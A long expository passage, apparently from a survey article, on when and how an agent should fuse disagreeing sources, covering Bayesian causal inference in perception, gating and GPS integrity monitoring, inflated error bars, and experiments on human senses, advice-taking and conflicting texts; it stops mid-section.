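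The model assumes that the sources' errors are independent. When they aren't, the problem can be hard to notice because the shared error can make the sources agree. Suppose a fault in a shared power supply makes two thermometers read 12 degrees when the air is at 5. The model gives a 98% probability of a common cause and a fused estimate of 11.9 degrees. It is right about the common cause, since both thermometers measure the same air. But their agreement came from the fault, and the estimate is almost 7 degrees too high.

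*Closing the loop on multisensory interactions* (Tong, Parisi and colleagues, 2018) describes the two hypotheses as exhaustive and mutually exclusive, but in a real cold store there are others. B might be stuck, or it might be in the next aisle, where the temperature is different but depends on the same cooling unit. Acerbi and colleagues allow for the second case with a prior under which separate values are still related.

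The observer's conclusion also depends on the prior probability of a common cause. Körding and colleagues hold this prior constant within an experiment but note that elsewhere it would depend on timing, experience, context and many other factors. An agent that learns that someone was rearranging the shelves might lower the prior from 0.9 to 0.5 before looking at the readings. With readings of 4 and 7, the probability of a common cause would then be 66% instead of 94%.

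### More evidence and more sources

Later models use more evidence than a single gap. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* uses both the number of flashes and beeps and their timing to infer whether they share a cause. *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* pools the evidence from three successive pairs of flashes and beeps. Suppose the agent in the cold store polls both thermometers three times while the temperature is steady, and the readings average 4 and 10. If the noise in each poll is independent, the probability of a common cause drops from 56% to 0.2%. Repeated polling can therefore show that a gap is too persistent to be noise.

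The problem gets harder as sources are added. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) deals with one sound and several visible objects that might have made it. It infers which visual information, if any, should help locate the sound. Yu and colleagues extend the original model to any number of sources, but they consider only two hypotheses, that all the sources share one cause or that all have different causes. They estimate the probability of each hypothesis by drawing possible sets of true values from the prior and weighting each set by how well it predicts the readings. With about 1,000 samples, the rate of wrong conclusions stayed below 5% for both three and ten sources.

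Those two hypotheses leave out most of the possibilities. If someone moves one of ten thermometers, the other nine still share a cause, so neither hypothesis is true. There are 5 ways to divide three sources into groups with a common cause, and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Shams and Beierholm note that the problem grows faster than exponentially and that exact calculation soon becomes impractical. They discuss approximations, such as sampling only some of the possibilities, but how the brain handles the many sights and sounds of an ordinary scene is still unknown.

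## How large a gap should stop an agent from fusing?

In the causal inference model, the probability of a common cause falls smoothly as the gap between two readings grows. Many agents need a yes-or-no rule, so they can set a cut-off at the gap where this probability drops to a chosen level, t, and stop fusing there. With t at 0.5, the agent fuses whenever a common cause is the more likely explanation. Another value may be better if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

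### Deriving the cut-off

Let g be the gap and s its standard deviation when two working sources measure the same thing, so that s = √(a + b). Let S be the standard deviation of the prior and p the prior probability of a common cause. Suppose that the prior is broad, meaning that S is much larger than s, and that both readings are near its centre. The likelihoods from the previous section then simplify to

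P(x, y | C = 1) ≈ exp(−g²/2s²) / (2πsS)

P(x, y | C = 2) ≈ 1 / (2πS²)

The gap matters only under a common cause, because separate causes make all pairs of readings near the centre about equally probable. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives (S/s) × exp(−g²/2s²). The agent multiplies this by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), to get the posterior odds. Setting those equal to t/(1 − t), taking logarithms and solving for g gives

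cut-off ≈ s × √(2[ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(S/s) − ln(t/(1 − t))])

In the cold store, s is 2.24 degrees, S is 10 and p is 0.9. With t at 0.5, the terms in the square brackets are 2.20, 1.50 and 0, so the cut-off is about 6.1 degrees, or 2.7 times s. The full posterior gives 6.2 degrees when A reads 4.

The approximation is worse for unusual readings. If A reads 25, the full posterior allows B to read up to 8.5 degrees higher, because two unrelated temperatures would rarely both be so far above the usual 5. The approximation also gets worse as the noise approaches the prior spread. If both thermometers were twice as noisy, the formula would give 11.0 degrees and the full posterior 12.0.

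| Change to the example | Cut-off in degrees | Cut-off as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Both thermometers half as noisy | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Prior probability of a common cause 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Prior probability of a common cause 0.99 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Prior spread 100 degrees | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Fusing stops below a posterior of 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Noise has the largest effect because it multiplies everything else, while the other quantities appear only inside logarithms. A prior ten times as broad raises the cut-off by only 1.6 degrees. An agent therefore needs a good estimate of the noise but can use a rough one for the prior spread. The terms in the brackets can add up to less than zero, in which case the agent would never fuse. This would happen if p were 0.1, because even two identical readings near 5 degrees would have only about a one-in-three chance of sharing a cause.

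A fixed percentage can't work as the threshold for all sources, though it would be simpler. A 5% difference is a serious conflict between two laboratory balances accurate to 0.1%, but remarkably good agreement between two guesses at the size of a crowd that are each typically 30% off. For temperatures, the percentage also depends on the units. A reading of 10°C is 150% higher than one of 4°C, but the same readings differ by 28% in Fahrenheit and 2% in kelvin.

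*Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* compares a fixed cut-off with the full posterior in a system that uses microphones and a camera to find the direction of a sound. Always fusing the sound with the nearest suitable object on camera doubled the average error, from 30.4 to 61.5 degrees, because most of the sounds came from outside the camera's view. Fusing only when the two directions were within 20 degrees of each other gave an average error of 29.6 degrees, and averaging by the posterior gave 29.5. For sounds from visible objects, the posterior reduced the error by 2.75 degrees and the fixed cut-off by 1.94. For the other sounds, the posterior increased the error by 0.26 degrees and the cut-off by 0.08.

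The placement of the cut-off may partly explain these differences. With the system's noise levels and prior, and one object in view, the posterior is still 84% at a gap of 20 degrees and falls to 50% only at about 29 degrees. The fixed rule was therefore stricter than a cut-off at t = 0.5, and the experiment doesn't show how well a better-placed cut-off would have done.

### The chi-square gate

Engineers often don't know the prior probability of a common cause. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes gating, a test that requires only the noise statistics. Tracking filters, which predict where a moving object will be and correct the prediction with each new measurement, use this test. For a single quantity, the filter squares the gap between prediction and measurement and divides by the variance of that gap. If the measurement belongs to the object and the noise is Gaussian,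 the result follows a chi-square distribution. The filter rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold chosen from that distribution.

The 99% point for one quantity is 6.63. For the two thermometers, this gives a cut-off of √6.63 × 2.24, or about 5.8 degrees. The textbook calls a 99% gate wide and conservative because it keeps nearly all true matches. In dense traffic, it can still reduce the number of radar detections that might belong to one vehicle from dozens to a handful.

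The gate and the causal inference model give similar cut-offs here only because p is 0.9. If someone has been rearranging the shelves and p is 0.5, the model's cut-off falls to 3.9 degrees but the gate's stays at 5.8. The gate would fuse readings of 4 and 9 degrees, although the probability that they share a cause is only 29%. A gate fixes how often the agent wrongly separates readings that share a cause, but not how often it wrongly fuses ones that don't.

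The threshold also has to rise with the number of quantities in a measurement, because each one adds its own noise. *FusionCore* (2026), a filter for robots, has a separate threshold for each sensor. At the 99.9% level, it uses 10.83 for a compass heading, which is one number, and 16.27 for a satellite position, which is three. In one test, a false jump of 500 metres in the satellite position scored 60,505, so the filter ignored it.

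The drawback of scaling the gap by its noise is that a very noisy source is within a few standard deviations of almost everything. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) notes that scaled distance is not the best way to match measurements to objects when uncertainties are large, and derives a measure from the likelihood instead. The ln(S/s) term in the cut-off formula makes a similar correction, because agreement between noisy sources is weaker evidence of a common cause than agreement between precise ones.

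Gating can also bias an agent's estimate of its sensors' noise. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that measurements that pass a gate may no longer follow the chi-square distribution, even if all the filter's assumptions are correct. With a 99% gate, the variance of the gaps that pass is 7.5% lower than the true variance. An agent that estimates noise from these gaps alone will overestimate its sensors' precision and make the next gate too narrow.

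### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has explicit limits for both kinds of mistake. A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time. With a fifth, it can check whether the signals are consistent, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

*Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159* (Lee and Van Dyke, 2002) explains where the limits come from. The receiver may give dangerously misleading information without a warning at most once in 10 million hours of use. Undetected satellite faults occur about once in 10,000 hours, so the receiver may miss at most one dangerous fault in 1,000. It may raise a false alarm on at most one check in 3 million.

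Suppose the agent in the cold store compares its thermometers once a minute, and the noise is independent each time. The 99% gate would raise about 14 false alarms a day. The aviation limit would allow about one every six years, but the cut-off would have to be 5.1 times s, or 11.4 degrees. A fault would then need to shift a reading by about 18 degrees for the agent to detect it 99.9% of the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a fault of that size would move the fused estimate by almost 15 degrees if it were in A and by less than 4 if it were in B.

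Receivers make a similar calculation for the satellite whose failure would be hardest to detect. This gives the protection level, the largest position error a fault could cause before the receiver would detect it at the required rate. Lee and Van Dyke give limits for this error of 2 nautical miles en route and 0.3 nautical miles on a non-precision approach, a landing approach without vertical guidance. If the protection level exceeds the limit, monitoring is unavailable. By that standard, two such thermometers could never monitor vaccines that must stay within 3 degrees of 5. The agent would need more thermometers, better ones, or a manager who accepts more false alarms.

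Pilots also need to know when the check isn't working. *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two messages. One means that the receiver has too few satellites to check the position, which may still be good. The other means that the receiver has found an inconsistency. Without the first message, a pilot might assume that no warning meant the signals agreed.

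*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels...* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to road vehicles, combining satellite signals with motion sensors. One check rejects any signal more than five standard deviations from its predicted value. If later checks find an inconsistency, the system withdraws its bound on the position error but continues to navigate. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested the system by adding errors to satellite signals recorded on a drive in Hong Kong. It gave a position at all 1,311 time steps and withdrew the bound at 15 of them. Whenever it gave a bound, the true error was within it.

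All these rates depend on knowing how likely large errors are. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of uncertainties in scientific measurements, notes that gross mistakes can produce errors close to a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails than a Gaussian (bell curve). Gaussian noise exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million measurements, while a Cauchy error exceeds five times its typical size about once in eight. Assuming heavier tails doesn't always make a system more cautious, though. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that Gaussian models widened to cover satellites' rare large errors can exaggerate the overall uncertainty. In their simulations, a more realistic model gave tighter protection levels.

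### What a third source adds

A gap between two readings doesn't show which is wrong, although past failure rates may point to one of them. *Not Normal* describes several measurements of radioactive half-lives by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that disagreed with other results for years. Eventually someone discovered that a ring holding the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

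Suppose A reads 4 and B reads 14, and the agent adds thermometer C, which is as precise as A and hangs beside it. C reads 5. The agent can now leave out each reading in turn. Without B, A and C differ by 1 degree, well within the noise. Without A, B and C differ by 9, and without C, A and B differ by 10, both at least four times the standard deviation of the gap. B is therefore the outlier. Lee and Van Dyke describe the same procedure for satellites, in which the receiver drops the satellite whose removal leaves the most consistent set. This is why a receiver needs six satellites, or five and a barometric altimeter, to remove a bad signal from its position.

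C shows that B's reading is different, but B could still be either broken or correctly measuring warm air by the door. A thermometer beside B would show which, so it matters where the agent puts the third source.

Leaving out one source at a time also works best when only one is wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that this method can remove the wrong signal when buildings block or reflect several at once. Yan and colleagues describe a 2002 incident in which a single faulty correction for the atmosphere gave several GPS satellites errors of up to 16 metres. In such cases the faulty sources may agree with each other and outweigh the good ones.

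Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, found similar problems when they used a language model to collect crystal measurements from published papers. Voting can select an error that many papers have copied, so they recommend recording how many independent sources support each value.

An agent can sometimes use physical laws to identify a wrong value without a third report. Manoj and colleagues checked three papers by hand and found that 30 of the 112 values their software had accepted were defective. Simple checks, mostly for values that a crystal's symmetry rules out, caught 21 of the 30. The size of a gap can also be a clue, because a value almost exactly ten or a hundred times the others probably has a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit. In the cold store, readings of 4 and 39 would suggest that someone had switched B to Fahrenheit. Manoj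 and colleagues store such a correction as a proposal and keep the original value.

### Fusing with a wider error bar

An agent that can't identify the faulty source may still want a single estimate. One option is to fuse the readings and multiply the stated error by the Birge ratio, as physicists do. For n sources the ratio is

R = √(χ²/(n − 1)), where χ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/σᵢ²

Here x̄ is the weighted average and σᵢ is the standard deviation of source i's error. With two sources, R is the gap divided by s. Readings of 4 and 10 give an R of 6/2.24, or about 2.7, so the estimate stays at 5.2 degrees but its standard deviation grows from 0.89 to about 2.4.

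The Particle Data Group calls R the scale factor. *Systematic treatment of hypernuclear data and application to the hypertriton* (2022), which follows the group's method, multiplies the error by R when R is between 1 and 2, assuming that some of the measurements' stated errors are too small. For the two thermometers, R is already above 2. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* describes a Bayesian version that multiplies R by a further √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). This version needs at least four sources, because fewer provide too little information about how wrong the stated errors are.

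The choice of factor is partly a convention. For the 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, the Birge ratio was 3.6, but *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* calculates that a factor of 2.8 is enough for them to pass a standard test of consistency. Physicists may instead drop measurements. For ten inconsistent measurements of a short-lived particle, *Pseudoscalar meson dominance, the pion-nucleon coupling constant and the Goldberger-Treiman discrepancy* (2025) considers both removing two as outliers and keeping all ten with their errors multiplied by 1.6.

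*Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) discusses models that treat the unknown errors explicitly instead of multiplying all the stated errors by the same number. Random-effects meta-analysis, a related method that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, assumes that the true values differ between trials, for example because a drug works better in some groups of patients than in others. The analyst estimates the variance of these true values, τ², and adds it to each source's own variance before calculating the weights.

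For two sources, a simple estimate of τ² is the value that makes the expected squared gap equal the observed one:

a + b + 2τ² = g²

With readings of 4 and 10, τ² is 15.5. The variances become 16.5 for A and 19.5 for B, so the weights are nearly equal (0.54 and 0.46). The estimate is 6.8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Unlike the Birge ratio, this method moves the estimate towards the noisier source, because most of each variance is now τ², which is the same for both sources.

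| Method, for readings of 4 and 10 | Estimate | Standard deviation | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 5.2 | 0.89 | One temperature, if the stated errors are right |
| Birge ratio | 5.2 | 2.4 | One temperature, if all the stated errors are too small by the same factor |
| Random effects | 6.8 | 3.0 | The average over places like these two |
| Keeping apart | 4 at A, 10 at B | 1 at A, 2 at B | Two temperatures |

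An agent can honestly widen the error bar if the sources measure the same thing and nobody knows which sources' errors are too small. *Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* gives this reason for enlarging all the errors. An agent can honestly report a random-effects average if someone wants to know about the whole group, as long as it also reports how much the group's members differ. In the cold store, τ is 3.9 degrees, and the manager can learn more about the risk to the vaccines from that spread than from the average.

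But if A is at the back and B is by the door, the wider error bar hides the danger. An estimate of 5.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.4 implies a 12% chance that the store is above 8 degrees. If B is working, its reading alone implies an 84% chance that the air by the door is above 8, so the vaccines there are probably spoiling. The manager can't locate them from a single temperature estimate, whatever its error bar.

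Manoj and colleagues therefore treat a large Birge ratio as a reason to check whether the reports describe different conditions before calling any of them wrong. This is often hard to check afterwards. Of 232 measurements their software accepted, 39% had the same description as another measurement from the same paper but a value that differed by more than 10%. When the description included only the material, the property, the temperature and the strain on the crystal, the figure was 72%. Some of these conflicts may be errors, but others could come from conditions that nobody recorded. Similarly, an agent that stores the readings of A and B without their locations can't later tell whether a thermometer was broken or was in a warm corner.

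## What do people do when their senses, advisers or texts disagree?

Experiments on people's senses directly test the weighting rule and the causal inference model. Both make less exact predictions about advice and written texts, because nobody knows precisely how reliable a colleague or a newspaper is.

### Small conflicts between the senses

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the weighting rule with vision and touch. Four people judged the height of a simulated ridge, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. Two motorised devices pressed back on their fingertips, and a display showed the ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots. To make vision less reliable, the experimenters moved the dots randomly nearer or further away.

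People examined two ridges for a second each and said which was taller. Ernst and Banks first measured the height difference people needed to answer correctly 84% of the time using touch or vision alone. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch, and for vision it rose from 4% with a clear image to 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of people's errors, so the weighting rule gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest.

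The experimenters then made one of the ridges look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. Suppose a ridge looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, and someone judges it equal to a ridge that both looks and feels 57 mm tall. The perceived height is five-sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so vision has a weight of 0.83. The weights Ernst and Banks measured this way were close to the predictions. The amount of noise changed randomly from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted their weights within the one second they had.

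Judgements were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. This is important evidence that people combined the two, because someone who relied on vision in some trials and touch in others could produce the same average weights but wouldn't become more precise.

The results were similar for sight and sound. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration* (Alais and Burr, 2004), people judged which of two events was further to the left. The events were clicks, blurred blobs of light, or both together. The standard deviation of people's errors was about 6 degrees for the clicks, and ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blobs to 20 for the largest. When a click and a small blob came from slightly different places, people located the event near the blob, just as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet.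 With the largest blobs, they located it near the click.

When blobs were about as hard to locate as clicks, seeing and hearing both together reduced six people's errors by an average factor of 1.425, close to the 1.414 (√2) predicted for two equally reliable senses. The improvement over the better sense was too small to distinguish from chance for most individuals, but it was clear in the group average.

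Both experiments made it easy to believe that the two signals had a common cause. Alais and Burr asked people to imagine a single event, like a ball hitting the screen. Ernst and Banks kept the conflicts below 11% of the ridge's height, and none of their four participants noticed any. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that people combine vision and touch in this way mainly when the two signals come from the same place. Experimenters need larger conflicts to test whether people know when to stop fusing.

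### One event or two?

Körding and colleagues tested their causal inference model on 19 students, who saw brief flashes on a screen and heard bursts of noise through headphones. Each flash and sound came from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right of centre. After each trial, the students pressed one button for where they had seen the flash and another for where they had heard the sound, and they were not told whether they were right.

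With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. When the researchers fitted it to half of the data and tested it on the rest, it explained 96%. They report 56% for forced fusion. They also compared how probable each student's answers were under several models. The table shows each model's average difference in log-likelihood from the causal inference model, where a more negative number means a worse fit.

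| Model | Log-likelihood relative to causal inference |
|---|---|
| Causal inference, minimising squared error | 0 |
| Causal inference, choosing the most probable position | −11 |
| Interaction prior of Roach and colleagues | −18 |
| Interaction prior of Bresciani and colleagues | −22 |
| Never fusing | −25 |
| Always fusing | −311 |

A model that never fuses the two senses fitted the data far better than one that always fuses them. The students' errors had a standard deviation of about 2 degrees for vision and about 9 degrees for hearing, so always fusing would have moved the perceived location of the sound about 95% of the way to the flash, but it moved much less. The fitted prior probability of a common cause was 0.28. With these parameters, even a flash and a sound that both seem to come from straight ahead have only a 39% probability of sharing a cause.

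This prior varies between experiments. The flash and the sound came from the same position in about 20% of the trials with both, and the students may have gradually learned this. But Wozny and colleagues used the same mix of positions, with loudspeakers hidden behind the screen instead of headphones, and found an average prior of 0.57. With their average parameters, the probability for a flash and a sound straight ahead would be 81%. The designer of an AI agent therefore can't simply copy a prior from experiments on people.

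The noise in each sense also affects when people stop fusing. Shams and Beierholm describe an experiment by Rohe and Noppeney in which people attributed signals to a common cause over a narrower range of gaps when the visual signal was clearer. The cut-off in the previous section narrows for the same reason.

The model has also correctly predicted results in new situations. In the rubber-hand illusion, people watch someone stroke a fake hand while they feel strokes on their own hidden hand, and they start to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Shams and Beierholm report that a causal inference model predicted that the illusion could occur without any stroking, because the hand's position alone could be enough evidence. Experiments confirmed this through people's reports and the electrical conductance of their skin.

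### Why a sound can seem to move away from a light

Körding and colleagues also applied their model to an earlier experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which people pointed to where a sound came from and said whether they perceived the sound and a light as one event or two. The model explained 72% of the variance in the one-or-two judgements. People were less likely to say "one" when the sound and light were farther apart, but they sometimes said "two" even when both were in the same place, because sensory noise made them seem apart.

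People pointed close to the light when they said "one", but when they said "two" they pointed past the sound, on the side away from the light. Researchers call this second effect negative bias. It was puzzling because in earlier models a light could only shift the perceived location of a sound toward itself or have no effect.

Körding and colleagues attribute negative bias to sorting the trials by what people said. Suppose a sound comes from straight ahead, a light is 5 degrees to the right, and errors in hearing have a standard deviation of 8 degrees. The listener says "one" if the sound seems to be within 10 degrees of the light (from 5 degrees left to 15 degrees right) and "two" otherwise. They say "two" in about 30% of trials, mostly because noise made the sound seem far to the left. In those trials, the sound's average perceived position is 7 degrees left of centre. In the other trials,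 it is 3 degrees right of centre, even before any fusion with the light. The errors average to zero across all the trials.

The light doesn't shift the perceived location of the sound away from itself in any individual trial. The causal inference model also produces negative bias, and it explained 87% of the variance in people's biases. Anyone who tests an AI agent could make the same mistake by looking only at the cases in which it reported a conflict, because those cases would include unusually many extreme errors even if the agent's estimates were unbiased overall.

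### What individuals do

A model that fits a group's average answers may not describe each person in the group. According to *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, people's answers shift gradually from integration to segregation as the gap between the cues grows. But a gradual average can also come from people who fuse the cues completely in some trials and not at all in others. *Decoding self-motion* warns that such averages are not unique to Bayesian causal inference.

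Wozny and colleagues ran a large version of the flash-and-sound experiment, in which 146 people each completed 525 trials, and analysed each person separately. For 110 of them, one of the three strategies described earlier fitted clearly better than the other two. Probability matching, in which a person chooses a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, was the best fit for 82 of these people, model averaging for 18 and model selection for 10. Matching was also the most common strategy among all 146 people, at 64%.

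This is surprising because matching does worse than always choosing the likelier option, as in the cold store. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons that pay out 70% and 30% of the time, where matching wins 58% of the time and always pressing the better button wins 70%.

Repeating identical trials helps test whether people choose at random. If someone gives one answer with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, they will answer the same way twice only 58% of the time. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, found that practised observers were more consistent than probability matching predicts. Some of the apparent matching may therefore come from a less random strategy that varies for reasons the experimenter can't see, such as changes in attention or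 in how much evidence someone requires.

The question experimenters ask also matters. Acerbi and colleagues physically moved 11 people in one direction while a display showed movement in the same direction or in one up to 40 degrees away. In some sessions, people said whether the two directions were the same. In others, they said only whether they had physically moved to the left or right of straight ahead.

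All participants considered the gap between the directions when judging whether the directions were the same, but not all clearly followed the Bayesian model. Some might have used a fixed cut-off, which wouldn't widen when the display became less reliable. For several participants, the left-or-right answers alone were compatible with forced fusion, which Acerbi and colleagues could rule out only by analysing both tasks together.

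Earlier studies had suggested that people combine the direction they see themselves moving with the direction they feel, however much the two conflict, even when they differed by 90 degrees in one experiment. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation*, de Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff (2017) tested several kinds of movement and found that people did take into account whether both signals probably had the same cause. Their data also suggested that people tolerate less conflict when the movement lasts longer. In a short trial, an observer may not have enough evidence to tell the two directions apart.

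### Can people still notice a conflict after fusing?

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, asked whether people who fuse two cues can still use them separately. According to *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, people had to find the odd one out of three objects, two of which were identical. In one version of the experiment, they judged size by vision and touch. In the other, they judged a surface's slant from two visual cues, its texture and the difference between the two eyes' images.

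The informative trials were those in which the odd object's cues conflicted. Suppose the two visual cues have equal weights, and the odd surface's texture indicates 10 degrees more slant than the other surfaces while the difference between the eyes' images indicates 10 degrees less. The fused slant is the same for all three surfaces, so someone who could use only the fused slant would have to guess and would be right a third of the time, while someone who could still use either cue separately would easily find the odd surface.

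With two visual cues, people missed odd surfaces that they should have been able to find from one cue alone. The effect was weaker when one cue came from vision and the other from touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that fusion is mandatory within a sense but not between senses.

*Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* argues that this conclusion goes too far. People could detect an odd surface whose fused slant matched the others if the conflict between its cues was large enough, which would be impossible if fusion within vision were mandatory. For the visual cues, the paper's causal inference model predicted people's detection limits with an error of 2.6 degrees, compared with 3.9 and 5.0 for two simpler models. For vision and touch, its error was 0.8 mm, only slightly better than the other models' 0.9 and 1.1.

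The fitted prior probability of a common cause was higher for the two visual cues than for vision and touch. This makes sense because two visual cues at the same point nearly always come from the same surface, while people often look at one object as they handle another. As in the previous section, a higher prior means that cues can disagree more and still be fused.

Hillis and colleagues' participants often noticed when vision and touch conflicted, and used the conflict to find the odd object. So a larger conflict between these senses can be useful information, although Ernst and Banks found that people don't notice small ones.

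*Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* later measured how much sensitivity people lose when they fuse conflicting visual cues. It used a measure called d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. Fourteen typically developing adolescents scored 1.37 with one cue and 1.03 with the other, but only 0.54 when both were present and conflicted, so they did worse with both cues than with either alone. Sixteen autistic adolescents scored 1.54 and 0.96 with single cues and 0.92 with conflicting cues, about as well as with their weaker cue. Because the groups were small, these comparisons are only modest evidence that autistic people fuse less.

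People can also weight cues by reliability without losing access to each one. In *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion*, people who had learned that certain shapes went with certain colours used shape to improve their estimates of colour, but they could still use colour separately when the shape conflicted with it.

### Is human perception optimal?

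The close match between people and the weighting rule led many researchers to describe perception as optimal. Rahnev and Denison challenged this in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018). They reviewed many experiments in which people fell short of the best possible performance, for example because they gave cues the wrong weights, required too much or too little evidence, or misjudged their own accuracy. Rahnev and Denison also argued that calling perception "optimal" explains little, because the label depends on what researchers assume about a person's goals and limitations. They urged researchers instead to build detailed models of what people do across many tasks.

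Other researchers replied in the same journal. In *Credo for Optimality*, Stocker agreed that labelling behaviour optimal or suboptimal doesn't help in comparing models, but argued that assuming optimality had helped researchers find good models. He proposed keeping the assumption and adding the brain's limitations to it. Rahnev and Denison responded that behaviour is sensible but not globally optimal.

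Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret people's errors. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* cites eight studies in which people gave one of their senses too much weight, but notes that such studies couldn't distinguish people who use the wrong rule from people who use the right rule but calculate imprecisely. Alais and Burr suggest that differences in training and instructions might explain why people in one experiment relied on vision more than the weighting rule predicts.

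More complicated tasks also reveal larger losses of information. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose between more than two options, and found that most of the information in people's sensory representations didn't reach the stage at which they made their decisions. The much more common two-option experiments can't fully show this loss.

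Optimal-looking answers also don't prove that the brain calculates probabilities explicitly. Ernst and Banks suggest that neurons could produce the right weights by multiplying the activity of two populations, without calculating any variances. Ghosh and Butler describe a detector that responds to correlations in time between two senses and reproduces both the weighting of cues and the breakdown of fusion when signals are out of sync. Testing only an AI agent's answers may likewise not show which method it uses.

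The evidence for near-optimal behaviour is strongest for simple judgements about sights, sounds and touch. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts these with judgements such as guessing someone's occupation from a description, in which people neglect how common each occupation is. It attributes some of the difference to people failing to allow for noise in their own thinking. Someone who overlooks that noise would also trust their own opinion too much compared with an adviser's.

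### Disagreeing with an adviser

In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate a number, see another person's estimate, and then give a final answer. Researchers measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, suppose you think a bridge opened in 1900, an adviser says 1940, and you change your answer to 1912. Your weight of advice is 12/40, or 0.3.

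In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people gave more weight to their own opinions than to advice, and that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. Taking advice still made their answers more accurate, though not as accurate as they could have been.

The effect of distance on advice looks like causal inference in perception, where a sound has less influence on the perceived position of a light when the two are far apart. Ignoring a distant sound can be correct because it may come from a different object. But an adviser who has understood the question is estimating the same date as you, so the two estimates have a common cause in the sense used here. A large gap then means that at least one of you has made a large error, but it doesn't show which one. If you are equally well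 informed and your errors are independent, the midpoint has the lowest average squared error however far apart the estimates are.

People might still have good reasons to discount advice that is far from their own estimate. They know the reasons for their own estimate but often not the adviser's, and the adviser may have misread the question or confused two bridges. More knowledgeable people are also right to give their own estimates more weight if those estimates are more accurate. But it is a mistake to treat the gap between the two estimates as evidence against only the adviser.

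Moderately favoring one's own opinion reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The table assumes that the two people's errors are independent and that each person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years.

| What the person does | Average weight of advice | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 10 |
| Gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Adopts 30% of advice completely, at random, and ignores the rest | 0.3 | 10 |
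| Averages the two estimates | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Always picks the more accurate estimate | 0.5 | 6.0 |

Two people with the same average weight of 0.3 can therefore get very different results. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Soll and Larrick found that people often choose one of the two estimates instead of combining them, and that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

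Averaging works well because errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth. If a bridge opened in 1915, estimates of 1900 and 1940 are off by 15 and 25 years, but their average, 1920, is off by only 5. If it opened in 1890, both estimates are too late, by 10 and 50 years, and their average is off by 30. The average can therefore be less accurate than the better estimate, but its error is never larger than the mean of the two errors.

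In Soll and Larrick's analysis, whether to choose one judge or average the two depends on how likely you are to identify the better judge, how much the judges differ in accuracy, and how similar their errors are. With the equally good judges in the table, you would have to pick the more accurate estimate about 89% of the time to do as well as averaging, assuming that your chance of picking correctly doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. If one judge is consistently better, choosing that judge beats a plain average only when the other's errors have a standard deviation at least 1.7 times as large. The weighting rule would do better still, but you need to know how reliable both judges are to use it.

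Most of the people in Wozny and colleagues' experiment also seemed to decide in each trial whether the sight and the sound had a common cause, instead of averaging over both possibilities. But when they accepted a common cause, they fused the sight and the sound, whereas people who choose between two estimates of a bridge's date don't fuse them, even though both are about the same bridge.

### Reading texts that contradict each other

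Readers usually can't average conflicting claims in texts, and they may not know how reliable the writers are. In *Readers' Use of Source Information in Text Comprehension* (2012), Braasch and colleagues studied what readers do instead. People read short news stories, each containing two statements from different sources. The statements were consistent in some stories and contradictory in others.

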